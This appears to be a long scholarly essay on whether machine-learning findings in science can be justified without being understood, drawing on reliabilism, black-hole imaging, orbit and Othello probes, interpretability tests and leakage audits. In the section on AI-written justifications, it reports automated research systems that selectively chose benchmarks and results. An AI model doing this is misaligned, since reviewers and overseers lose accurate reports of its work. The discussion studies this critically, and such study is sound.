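Goldman's theory doesn't require people to have reasons to think their method is reliable. Durán and Formanek consider this too lax for science. Schelling's model of segregation, for example, may start from random positions, and if the program that generates them is faulty, the results are worthless. Researchers therefore need grounds for trusting each procedure they rely on, including the procedures that check other procedures. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

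They name four sources of reliability. All four are available for many conventional simulations, but a trained network that faces new conditions loses much of their support:

| Source | A conventional simulation | The kidney model at a second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Researchers compare the program with equations written beforehand, and its results with measurements | Engineers can check the training program, but nobody specified the function it should produce, and outcomes take five years to arrive |
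| Robustness analysis | Researchers build models with different structures and see whether they agree | Other networks may agree, but they learned from the same hospital's records |
| A history of successes and failures | Researchers keep methods that have worked and drop those that haven't | Neural networks have a long history, but this one has none at this hospital |
| Expert knowledge | Experts judge the assumptions and choose the settings | Kidney specialists can judge the inputs, but not how the model combines them |

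Durán and Formanek regard verification and validation as the stronger support because these methods draw on mathematics and measurement. They call expert knowledge weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic. At the second hospital, the kidney team would have to rely mostly on expert knowledge.

A deeper difficulty is that a model's reliability depends on which cases are counted. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) equates the probability of forming a true belief from a model's output with the model's accuracy over the relevant situations, so someone has to decide which situations are relevant. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that people can assess reliability at many levels and get different verdicts. Suppose the kidney model catches 800 of 1,000 cases and doctors working without it catch 700, but among the 100 cases in patients under 40, the model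 catches 50 and the doctors 65. For a patient aged 25, a rule of trusting whichever is more reliable favors the model if all patients are counted and the doctors if only those under 40 are. Dividing patients further by sex or diabetes could reverse the answer again.

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* also considers a stricter condition, which philosophers call safety. On this view, a person knows something only if a belief formed in the same way could not easily have been false. Even a correct alarm from the kidney model may fail this condition. If a high score depends on the doctor having ordered a urine test, and the doctor could just as easily have skipped it, the model could easily have missed the patient.

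Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends computational reliabilism to machine learning and groups the signs of reliability into three types: technical performance, connections to established science, and acceptance by communities that debate and replicate the results. To show why performance is not enough, he discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people with no convictions, and obtained an AUC of 0.954. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that it had not merely memorized the photographs. Durán denies that any of this justifies calling someone a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network's two categories have no connection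 to what scientists know about either.

That verdict seems right, but it is hard to derive from his own definition. He defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time, and by that measure the network did well on its photographs. To reject the network, he has to ask what the label "criminal" means and whether a face could carry information about it, which are questions of what Brodie calls interpretation. Reliabilism lets people justify a result without explaining how the model reached it, but they still need to know what the result means.

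### Microscopes and black holes

Defenders of opaque models often note that scientists trusted instruments before they understood them. Biologists had used microscopes for two centuries before Ernst Abbe explained in 1873 how diffraction, the spreading of light around small structures, contributes to the image. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that biologists' confidence in microscopes never depended mainly on optical theory. Technicians can draw a labelled grid, shrink it photographically until it is invisible to the eye, and make a metal copy. A microscope then shows the same grid and labels. Microscopes that work on unrelated physical principles also show the same small bodies in blood platelets, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if two different processes produced the same false image.

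Both checks work without an explanation of the microscope, but they give weaker support to trained models. A microscope's lenses stay the same from one laboratory to the next, but the kidney model's accuracy depends partly on why doctors order tests, and those reasons can differ between hospitals without any visible difference in the records.

Conventional simulations are a closer comparison, because they can be opaque too. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) examines the work of the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes that has imaged two giant black holes. One of them, Sagittarius A*, is at the centre of our galaxy. To learn about the gas falling into it from its image, physicists simulate hot gas in strong gravity and compare the simulations with 11 facts drawn from observation.

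None of the standard simulations matched all 11 facts. Two matched the nine that don't concern changes in brightness over time. Six less conventional simulations matched everything at first, but each failed at least one test when the physicists ran it for longer. The team couldn't tell whether the physics was incomplete, one of the measurements was wrong, or the computer's approximations were too crude. Doboszewski and Elder call these simulations opaque because nobody knows which features account for their successes and failures. The analysis involved no machine learning, and physicists can read the equations, so the opacity is partly Duhem's problem of not knowing which assumption to blame. The images do not depend on the simulations, and the ring in them is more trustworthy because several imaging methods produced it.

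Doboszewski and Elder conclude that scientists should judge an opaque method by the checks around it. They set four conditions:

- The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers keep track of biases that their choices may introduce.
- They first test the method in a domain they have already explored by other means.
- In a new domain, they trust the method only where its results agree with those of independent methods.

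A search for asteroid trails in old Hubble images met the first three conditions. Volunteers identified 1,488 trails, and a network trained on their work found 2,487 more. Astronomers checked these and confirmed 1,701, or about 68 percent. The network made the search manageable, but the astronomers' check justified each trail, and without it almost a third of the catalogue would have been doubtful.

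Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2022) trained a model to estimate how much matter a simulated universe contains from just one of its galaxies, and it was accurate to within about 10 percent. But a model trained on galaxies from one simulation program failed on galaxies from another, and because the model was opaque, it was hard to find out why.

Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence if the methods are not independent. An algorithm called PRIMO, trained on 30,720 simulated snapshots, produced a sharper image of the other black hole, M87*. The researchers had scaled those snapshots using a mass estimate that came partly from the original image, so the two images are not fully independent. PRIMO also adds detail finer than the telescopes can resolve, and no other method can check it.

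These conditions mostly limit opaque methods to work that a slower method could also do. That is still useful to astronomers, who in 2025 were publishing images from data collected in 2021, but it is much less useful when people want a model because nothing else can do its job, as with predicting kidney disease five years ahead. Doboszewski and Elder also note that a biased result in astronomy is unlikely to harm anyone seriously, which makes the field easier to experiment in.

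### Whether machine learning works without theory

Some philosophers think that machine learning differs from instruments and simulations in a more basic way. In 2020 Mieke Boon argued that no theory or law goes into a machine-learning process, and that we therefore learn nothing meaningful about the world from opaque models. Florian Boge similarly argues that a simulation begins with a conception of the phenomenon, whereas deep learning begins with a conception of the data.

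Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, replies that theory-free machine learning doesn't exist. Machine learning draws inferences from observed cases to new ones, so it needs assumptions, as both Hume and the no-free-lunch theorem imply. People introduce these assumptions when they formulate the problem, collect the data, design and train the model, and decide what counts as success. According to Andrews, machine learning is new in its potential for misuse and its lack of methodological standards, and philosophers who call it theory-free mistake bad practice for the nature of the method.

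AlphaFold is one of two cases Andrews compares. Its designers used biological knowledge at every stage. They gave the network related sequences from different species, because parts of a protein that change together during evolution are often in contact. They also penalised it during training for predicting impossible chemical bonds. Researchers then judged its predictions against measured structures.

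The other case is a popular way of analysing gene activity in single cells. A data set may cover thousands of genes in millions of cells. Researchers compress it first to tens of dimensions and then to two, and interpret clusters in the resulting plot as groups of similar cells. Advocates praise the procedure for avoiding human bias. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter (2021) tested it on a simple shape they had constructed. The plot obscured the shape and showed groups that weren't in the data.

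The compression methods are much easier to follow than AlphaFold, since anyone can look up their formulas, yet they gave worse results. Their users had not stated which features the plot should preserve or checked that it preserved them. This supports Andrews's view that standards matter more than the type of algorithm.

Andrews uses "theory" for any prior idea about the subject, which weakens the argument. In that sense the biologists with the misleading plots were also using theory, so using it can't be what separates good work from bad. Andrews can answer that good researchers state their assumptions openly, but two chosen cases don't show how often that leads to success. Boge's concern also still partly holds, because AlphaFold's designers built a great deal of theory into the network, but a biologist who uses a predicted structure still doesn't get an explanation of how the protein folds.

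### Verified and understood findings

Mathematics now provides the clearest examples of results that can be justified without an explanation. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, many with proofs that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. Mathematicians can be sure that a theorem with such a proof is correct before any of them knows why it holds.

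Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, propose that scientists should record such results as verified but not yet understood. A verified finding, in their terms, is one whose correctness somebody has checked by methods the field accepts, including replication and formal proof, so the word covers much of what Brodie calls validation. A finding is understood if members of the scientific community can also explain, defend and contest it. The proposal has four rules:

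- A paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any human can explain why it holds.
- An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
- Funders and institutions treat the work of explaining verified findings as research in its own right.
- That work begins with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those that many other findings depend on, and those that bear on what people should pursue.

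Heidari and Mohseni assume for the sake of argument that AI is more accurate than human researchers, so they can't defend understanding by pointing to the errors of current systems. They give three reasons for valuing it. Understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake. It also lets a community anticipate and correct failures, including failures of the AI systems it relies on, which may stop being accurate in new domains. Finally, people who cannot contest what they rely on do not really govern themselves.

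The most serious objection is that insisting on human understanding might lead to deaths if AI could find a cure years sooner without it. Heidari and Mohseni answer that their rules govern what scientists record as understood, not what doctors may prescribe, so a treatment that works in trials can reach patients while others study its mechanism. They add that when people use what nobody understands, they lose the ability to foresee and correct its effects, and that in the long run humanity has to be able to repair or replace the systems it depends on. In exceptional emergencies they would let researchers skip the work of understanding, provided that the people affected or their representatives decide this democratically, the researchers disclose it, and the results get priority for later study. They concede that explaining results that already work takes money away from finding new ones.

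Heidari and Mohseni also consider an objection they attribute to the philosopher Ortmann, that scientists have always depended on experts whose work they couldn't follow, and that such dependence requires only established reliability. They reply that when a scientist relies on a human expert, somebody still understands the result and can answer questions about it. They grant that reliability may be enough for knowledge, so they disagree with the reliabilists more about what science is for than about whether a result is justified. If people could independently confirm that an AI system was reliable and well-intentioned, the second of Heidari and Mohseni's three reasons would carry less weight, but the other two would not change.

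The labels would be useful for the kidney finding, though the team would need to apply them to each claim separately. The claim that the scores predict diagnoses at this hospital is verified but not understood. The claim that routine records reveal kidney disease is not yet verified. Even a complete explanation of the network would not mean that the finding was understood, for the reasons Oh and Jin give.

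### Justifications written by AI systems

Labels depend on people who can judge whether the evidence for a finding is sound. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, argues that peer reviewers cannot adequately judge this when an AI system has done the research and written the justification. Mo's reasons are that the justification may not reflect how the system reached its result, that there is more output than people can review, and that the finished paper may not reveal the kinds of mistakes these systems make. Luo and colleagues (2025), cited by Mo, found that two automated research systems sometimes chose favourable benchmarks or selected results after seeing them. Detecting this required the logs and code as well as the papers.

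Human researchers can't fully report how they reach their ideas either. Mo thinks we accept their explanations because they have reputations to lose, institutions can punish misconduct, and colleagues can question them. An AI system has no career at stake, and its answers to questions may be no more faithful than its paper.

Reichenbach's distinction suggests the reply that a justification should be judged on its own merits, whether or not it matches the process that led to the result. Mo accepts this for the knot theorem, where a reviewer needs only the proof. The reply is less convincing for findings from data, because the history of the search is part of the evidence. If a system wrote an entirely correct account of the best of forty kidney models, a reviewer who didn't know about the other thirty-nine would still be misled.

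The reviewer in this example needs a complete record of what the system did, which is easier to obtain than a faithful account of its internal reasoning. Mo proposes that research software create such records automatically, and agrees that this doesn't require anyone to interpret the network's internal activity. The remaining problem is the number of suggestions to check. If an AI system suggests 10,000 chemical compounds to a laboratory and 1 percent result from quirks in the data, someone has to find those 100 before the chemists waste months on them.

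Other AI systems could read the records, but then someone has to check those systems too, and Durán and Formanek could not end this same chain of checks. Mo believes it has to end in human judgement. For some claims it can also end in an observation, because anyone can compare a forecast about today's patients with their later diagnoses, whether a person or an AI wrote the paper.

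## Experiments on models whose correct answer is known

Nobody knows exactly how kidney disease develops, so researchers can't check a network that forecasts it well against the true mechanism. They can instead generate data from a known law, train a model on those data alone and check its predictions on new cases. Then they can test whether the model has also learned the law. Oh and Jin's two-drug example proved that a perfect predictor can have the wrong mechanism. Experiments with a known law can show whether this happens in conventionally trained networks.

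### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

Kepler could predict where a planet would be, but Newton's law of gravitation also gives the force on it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits well has also captured Newton's law.

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, with orbits shaped like those of known planets around other stars. The simulation computed every path from Newton's laws but left out the weak pulls between planets. The researchers recorded the positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next position in each sequence. Since a transformer normally predicts words, they divided each coordinate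 into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a word.

On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that a planet stays where it was last seen. At 100 steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

To find out what these predictions were based on, Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe. A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize from limited data in some ways rather than others. If a network has learned Newton's law, a little further training on a new task that depends on the law should be enough for it to generalize correctly from the examples.

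The probe is easiest to follow in a simpler experiment from the same paper. An object starts at the left end of a line with five positions, and at each step it moves left, moves right or stays put. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end at the second position. After training a network to predict the next move, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They gave each of the five positions a random label, 0 or 1, and labelled 100 sequences according to where they ended.
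2. They fine-tuned a copy of the network on these examples, which means that they trained it a little further.
3. They recorded the labels that the copy gave to other sequences.
4. They repeated this with 100 different sets of random labels.

Sequences that end at the same position always have the same correct label. A network that tracks the position should therefore always give them the same label, and it should often give different labels to sequences that end at different positions.

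For the orbits, "position" means a planet's full physical state (its location, velocity and the masses involved). The new tasks were simple functions of that state. The transformer often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in similar states.

### The false force laws

Newton's formula for the force between a star and a planet is F = G·m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues also tested the transformer on this law directly, by fine-tuning it on 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system. Its predictions for the remaining 99 percent were poor.

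They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression is a search through possible formulas for one that reproduces a set of numbers. They ran the search on five random samples, and it returned five different formulas, including these:

| Source of the forces | Formula, up to a constant |
|---|---|
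| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Transformer, second sample | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Transformer, fourth sample | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Transformer, fifth sample | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. When the researchers ran the same procedure with a simple method that received the true state of each system, the search returned Newton's law all five times. The examples therefore contained enough information, and the search could find the law.

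The formulas show only that the transformer's force predictions did not follow Newton's law. They do not show that it had learned five strange laws of gravity, because symbolic regression always returns some formula.

The fine-tuning data made the test fair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the force on it can't be calculated from its positions alone, but the data included two true forces from every test system, which is enough to determine the effect of the masses there. The researchers also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search returned m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

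### Othello and the line

The same paper applies the probe to Othello, a board game in which two players place pieces on 64 squares. The researchers trained five types of network on the move lists of 20 million games, without showing them a board. Each network's top-rated move was legal at least 99.2 percent of the time in Othello, and always legal on the five-position line.

The probe scores were much less impressive. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is no better than an uninformative model's. "Same" measures whether a network treats sequences alike when they lead to the same position or board, and "different" measures whether it tells sequences apart when they lead to different ones. The LSTM is an older type of network.

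| Network | Line, same | Line, different | Othello, same | Othello, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason for the low Othello scores. Two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and the networks confused such boards more often than others. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reproduce the whole board, the reconstructed boards often contained errors but still implied the right set of legal moves. Training on next moves rewards a network for predicting legal moves, and much of the board doesn't affect which moves are legal.

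The Othello scores are weaker evidence than the force predictions. Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better probe scores also do better on new tasks about the board, such as judging which player has more pieces. They support this with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, given without their signs. When calculated from the paper's tables, the correlations between the combined probe score and accuracy are negative on all three tasks, largely because one untrained network had by far the best combined score and some of the worst accuracy. Training on moves also raised the transformer's accuracy at judging who has more pieces from 75 to 96 percent without improving its probe scores, so it had evidently learned something about the board that the probe missed.

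### A transformer that computes the force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit failure to the 7,000 intervals. The transformer represents each interval by a list of 768 numbers, which are random at the start of training. These initial numbers don't show that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501, so the network has to learn the geometry of space from data, much as a language model learns which words are related.

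Liu and colleagues found that the transformer Vafa and colleagues had trained had learned this geometry only roughly. The best linear fit to its internal activations explained 86 percent of the variation in each coordinate. A circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. Newton's law depends on distance, which a network can't calculate accurately without accurate positions. More intervals also require more data. In small experiments with a simple wave, doubling the number of intervals required about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

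They then built three assumptions into new transformers:

- **Spatial smoothness:** The network receives coordinates as ordinary numbers, so nearby places look similar from the start.
- **Spatial stability:** With ordinary numbers, small errors build up until a simulated planet falls into its sun or flies away. The researchers added random noise to the past positions during training, which made the network better at correcting such errors.
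- **Temporal locality:** The network receives only the most recent positions.

The first two assumptions improved the predictions but did not produce Newton's law. A transformer that received the last 100 positions fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. Liu and colleagues could recover 99.8 percent of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions from the transformer's internal activity, but only about 90 percent of the variation in the force. When the transformer received only the last two positions, they recovered 99.9 percent for the force and about 90 percent for the ellipse.

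Some mathematics explains the change. Let **x** be a planet's position measured from its sun, r its distance, M the sun's mass and Δt a short time step. Newton's law then gives, approximately,

**x**(next) = 2**x**(now) − **x**(previous) − (Δt)² · GM · **x**(now)/r³.

The last term is the effect of the force. A network that receives only two positions needs an equivalent of this term to predict the third. It can't fit an ellipse instead, because two points don't determine one, even when the sun's position is known. A network that receives a hundred positions has enough points to fit the ellipse, so it can extend the curve without computing any force.

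The transformer succeeded here, but only in an easier setting. Liu and colleagues used one planet and a sun of constant mass, whereas the star's mass varied tenfold in the original simulations. Two positions give a planet's location and velocity but not the strength of the star's pull, so a network in the original setting would need at least three positions. Liu and colleagues also looked for the force in the network's internal activity instead of fine-tuning the network to predict forces, the test that the earlier transformer had failed.

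### Whether Newton's law was needed to choose the assumptions

Someone who had never heard of Newton could have chosen the first two assumptions. Smoothness means only that nearby places are alike, and engineers use noise to stabilise many kinds of prediction. The third is harder to justify in this way. Liu and colleagues explain that they tried a history of two positions because Newtonian mechanics is a second-order theory, in which the present and previous positions determine the next. They describe locality as a minimal assumption, and many people might guess that nature works by local rules, but that guess doesn't determine how short the history should be.

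A researcher who didn't know Newton's law could have tried every history length, but a held-out test would have favoured the transformers that used ellipses, because longer histories gave more accurate predictions. To find the force in the less accurate network, the researcher would have had to search for it, which requires the concept of force. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method only works for people who know what to look for. Lemos and colleagues had earlier recovered the law of gravitation from orbits, but their network had Newton's laws of motion built in.

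Researchers could choose between the two transformers without knowing the answer by testing them on disturbed orbits. If a passing star knocked a planet off course, a network that extends the old ellipse should fail, while one that computes the force from the current position should recover quickly. Liu and colleagues expect a difference of this kind but present it as speculation. The test would require new observations of disturbed planets, since the original data contain none.

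### Models that agree until conditions change

The ellipse and the force are an example of what D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on a held-out test. These models may behave very differently in other conditions.

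One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a simulated epidemic that follows a standard law. Each infected person infects others at a rate of β per day and remains infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Suppose this rate is 0.1, or about 10 percent a day. A disease with β = 0.2 that lasts ten days fits the early counts, and so does one with β = 0.6 that lasts two days. At the peak, however, about 15 percent of the population would be infected with the first disease and about 1.5 percent with the second. In their simulations, models that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. A doctor who measured how long patients stay infectious could help determine which model is right, but more early counts would not.

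The same thing happens with large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on distorted ones. Networks trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina also diverged on pictures from a type of camera not used in training. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) concludes that medical imaging researchers need stronger evidence before they call one model better than another, because chance differences between training runs can look like real improvements.

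In these cases, nobody could say exactly what rule each network followed. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* by training 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. The training examples fitted two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it opens.

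| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Valid | Valid | Yes |
| (() | Invalid | Invalid | Yes |
| ))(( | Valid | Invalid | No |

All 270 models were at least 99 percent accurate on new strings of the kinds used in training. On 1,000 strings for which the rules disagree, some models followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A third group used only the first bracket, although they could not have used that shortcut on ordinary strings, where it misclassifies half of the invalid ones. Models with one layer never learned the nesting rule. Among models with two or three layers, the rule a model followed depended on the training settings and the random seed.

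Li and colleagues could often tell from a model's internal activity which rule it would follow. In some models, components called attention heads responded to whether more brackets had closed than opened so far. Models that showed this pattern on ordinary strings usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. Yet when the researchers disabled these heads, they found that some had been working against the nesting rule. An account of a model can therefore help predict its behaviour even if it is wrong about the cause. Such a prediction would be valuable to the kidney team before it sends its model to a second hospital. But Li and colleagues recognised the pattern because they already knew both rules, and the kidney team doesn't know the alternatives.

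### Testing the explanation methods

A known answer can also test methods for explaining models. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps this way. These maps highlight the parts of an image that are supposed to have influenced a network's output. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes how they replaced the network's parameters with random values, starting with the deepest layer and working back, and compared each new map with the original. Randomising the parameters destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects this learning should change substantially.

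Some maps hardly changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two methods that trace a network's output back to the pixels, as the best-known failures. A map can look convincing just because it picks out the edges of objects, which are in the image regardless of what the network does. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which should also change the maps. Passing both tests doesn't make a method useful, but failing either is a serious problem because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, a check on an explanation is worthless if no result could count against it.

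In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained image networks to rely on misleading clues, such as a small tag or a blurred background, and tested whether explanations would reveal the clue to someone who didn't know about it. The explanations were ineffective, especially for the blur. Some also indicated clues the network wasn't using. The kidney team is in the same position as someone who doesn't know the clue if it doesn't already suspect the urine-test order.

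Newer methods that examine a network's internal activity have similar problems. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the activity of one layer as a few active "features" out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. To check this, they have a language model describe each feature, then test whether the description predicts where in a text the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with their parameters replaced by random noise.

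In many settings, particularly with the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained models. The test could detect a complete lack of structure, because scores fell to near chance when the researchers kept the trained model but gave every word a new random code each time it appeared.

The features in the random copies may still have been real, because a random network passes on information about its input. Most of them responded to only one word or a few. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, which suggests more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high score does not guarantee that a feature reflects something the model learned. In the kidney model, a feature labelled "urine test ordered" might only repeat an entry in the record.

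*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such results to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. The paper repeats the mistake with a language model whose parameters were all random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, many measures of the model's activity correlated with whether a review was favourable, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

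A correction for multiple comparisons removes most such false findings, but some explanations of random networks are not due to chance. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and reporting only results that exceed those from the copy. This is much easier with a network than with a brain. For one common method, the comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made others look much smaller.

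Several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, because the network may contain more than one mechanism that could produce the behaviour. Comparing the network with a random copy won't show which explanation is right.

### From known laws to unknown ones

Failure in these experiments is more informative than success. The first orbit transformer had 20 billion tokens of error-free data and still predicted forces that did not follow Newton's law. This one case refutes the idea that accurate prediction proves a model has found the law. A success shows only that a method can recover one planted law in a simulation that contains nothing else. The same method may not work on hospital records, which also contain typing errors, missing tests and influences that nobody measured.

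The people running the test also have to know the answer. The inductive bias probe compares a network with a world model that someone has written down, which Vafa and colleagues list as a limitation for anyone trying to find out what a network has learned. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between verifying that a network has learned a concept somebody already suspects and discovering one that nobody has thought of. Experiments with planted answers are good for verification. If the kidney network contained a quantity unknown to medicine, a search for familiar quantities would miss it.

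Blind trials would be a fairer test of discovery. One team could simulate data from a law, and another could try to recover the law without knowing what kind it was, so nobody could use the answer to choose the length of the history. Repeating this with many laws would give a success rate. But people would already have been able to write down all of those laws, and the laws still missing from medicine or physics may be undiscovered because they are harder to find.

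### AI agents that investigate known answers

When there is no known answer to check a result against, people can still examine how the investigation was carried out. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined the work of AI agents, which are language models that choose and run their own experiments. They gave the agents problems with known answers in eight areas. In some areas, such as molecular simulation, the agent mainly had to follow a procedure correctly. In others, it had to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metals dissolved in a liquid or to work out a hidden circuit from measurements of its resistance.

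The study covered more than 25,000 runs with three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the programs that pass it instructions and results. The agents did well on guided procedures, but in chemical analysis and in identifying molecules from their spectra, even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60 percent on the hardest versions. A model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the variation in success that the researchers could explain, and the choice of scaffold for only 1.5 percent.

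The researchers then took a sample of the agents' written records and labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment to an answer. They also marked how the steps depended on one another, which made it possible to count bad habits:

- In 68 percent of the records, the agent obtained evidence and went on without using it.
- In 53 percent, it stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it. The figure was 63 percent in the areas that depended most on hypotheses.
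- In 71 percent, it never updated a belief.
- In 26 percent, it revised a belief because evidence had refuted it.
- In 7 percent, it brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis.

These rates should be read with some caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under study, did the labelling, though it agreed with human experts on 95.7 percent of labels in a sample of 25 records. A model may also use evidence without mentioning it, so its reasoning may have been better or worse than the written record suggests. Without the same counts for human chemists, it's hard to say how unusual these habits are. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may reason differently.

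The study's most useful finding for validation is that scoring only the final answers would have missed these habits. An agent that ignores its evidence can still name the right metal, but that gives little reason to trust its next answer. In the two areas where the agents struggled most, an agent's chance of succeeding on every attempt fell below 5 percent after four to six tries.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the way these agents work cannot justify the knowledge they produce. A separate check can still justify that knowledge, as Duede argued about hypotheses from opaque models. In the experiments, the known answers provided that check. For a compound that nobody has identified, a chemist could make the molecule the agent proposes and compare its spectrum with that of the sample.

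## Audits of published machine-learning findings

Most published machine-learning findings take far longer to check than a pair of spectra, which a chemist can compare in an afternoon. Often only the team that made a finding has tried to check it. Audits, in which other researchers re-examine published work, give some idea of how often these findings fail and how often anyone checks them.

### Algorithms that always return a pattern

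In February 2019 Genevera Allen, a data scientist then at Rice University, warned a scientific meeting in Washington about discoveries made by algorithms. According to Science News' *Why a data scientist warns against always trusting AI’s scientific discoveries*, Allen was worried about algorithms that search for unknown groups or relationships, not about tasks whose results people can easily check, such as counting craters on the moon. A clustering algorithm, for example, sorts patients by similarity into as many groups as it is told to find, whether or not the patients fall into groups at all. Such algorithms have found useful groups of breast cancer patients, but for colorectal cancer they have produced conflicting groups from different data sets.

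New data sets are expensive, so Allen proposed making many randomly altered copies of the existing one and running the algorithm on each. Groups that recur across the copies are probably real. This should eliminate patterns that depend on a few unusual patients, but it can't reveal a flaw that affects all the data. Every altered copy of the kidney records would still reflect the doctors' habit of ordering urine tests when they were worried.

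### How data leakage works

Data leakage is an error in which information unavailable in real use enters training or testing and inflates the measured accuracy. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a study that tried to predict high blood pressure and included drugs for high blood pressure among the inputs.

Suppose a clinic has records of 1,000 people, of whom 300 have high blood pressure. Of those 300, 240 take a drug for the condition, and 14 of the other 700 take it for other reasons. A model that flags everyone on the drug catches 80 percent of the cases, and 94 percent of the people it flags have the condition. A held-out test will confirm these figures, because those records also list the drug. But if the clinic then uses the model on people whose blood pressure nobody has measured, it will miss nearly every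 case, because doctors prescribe the drug after the diagnosis and hardly any of these people take it.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage, which fall into three groups:

- Test data get mixed up with training data. Researchers may have no separate test set, fill in missing values for both sets together, use both to choose the inputs, or leave copies of one record in each.
- The model receives an input it should not have, such as the blood-pressure drug.
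- The test cases differ from the cases the claim is about. They may be older than the training data, come from the same patients, or leave out the hard cases, as in a study of autism that excluded borderline diagnoses.

The guarantee that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a held-out test doesn't cover the published claim in any of these situations.

Whether an input counts as leakage can depend on the claim. A urine-test order is a legitimate input if the kidney team wants to predict which patients this hospital will diagnose. But if the team claims to detect the disease before doctors suspect anything, the order is leakage, because it shows the model that a doctor already had a suspicion. Kapoor and Narayanan say this judgement takes knowledge of the subject, and they offer no general rule for it.

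### A count of affected papers

To see how common leakage is, Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers had documented errors in their own fields. In 2023 they had 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together identified 294 affected papers. By May 2024 the list had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*.

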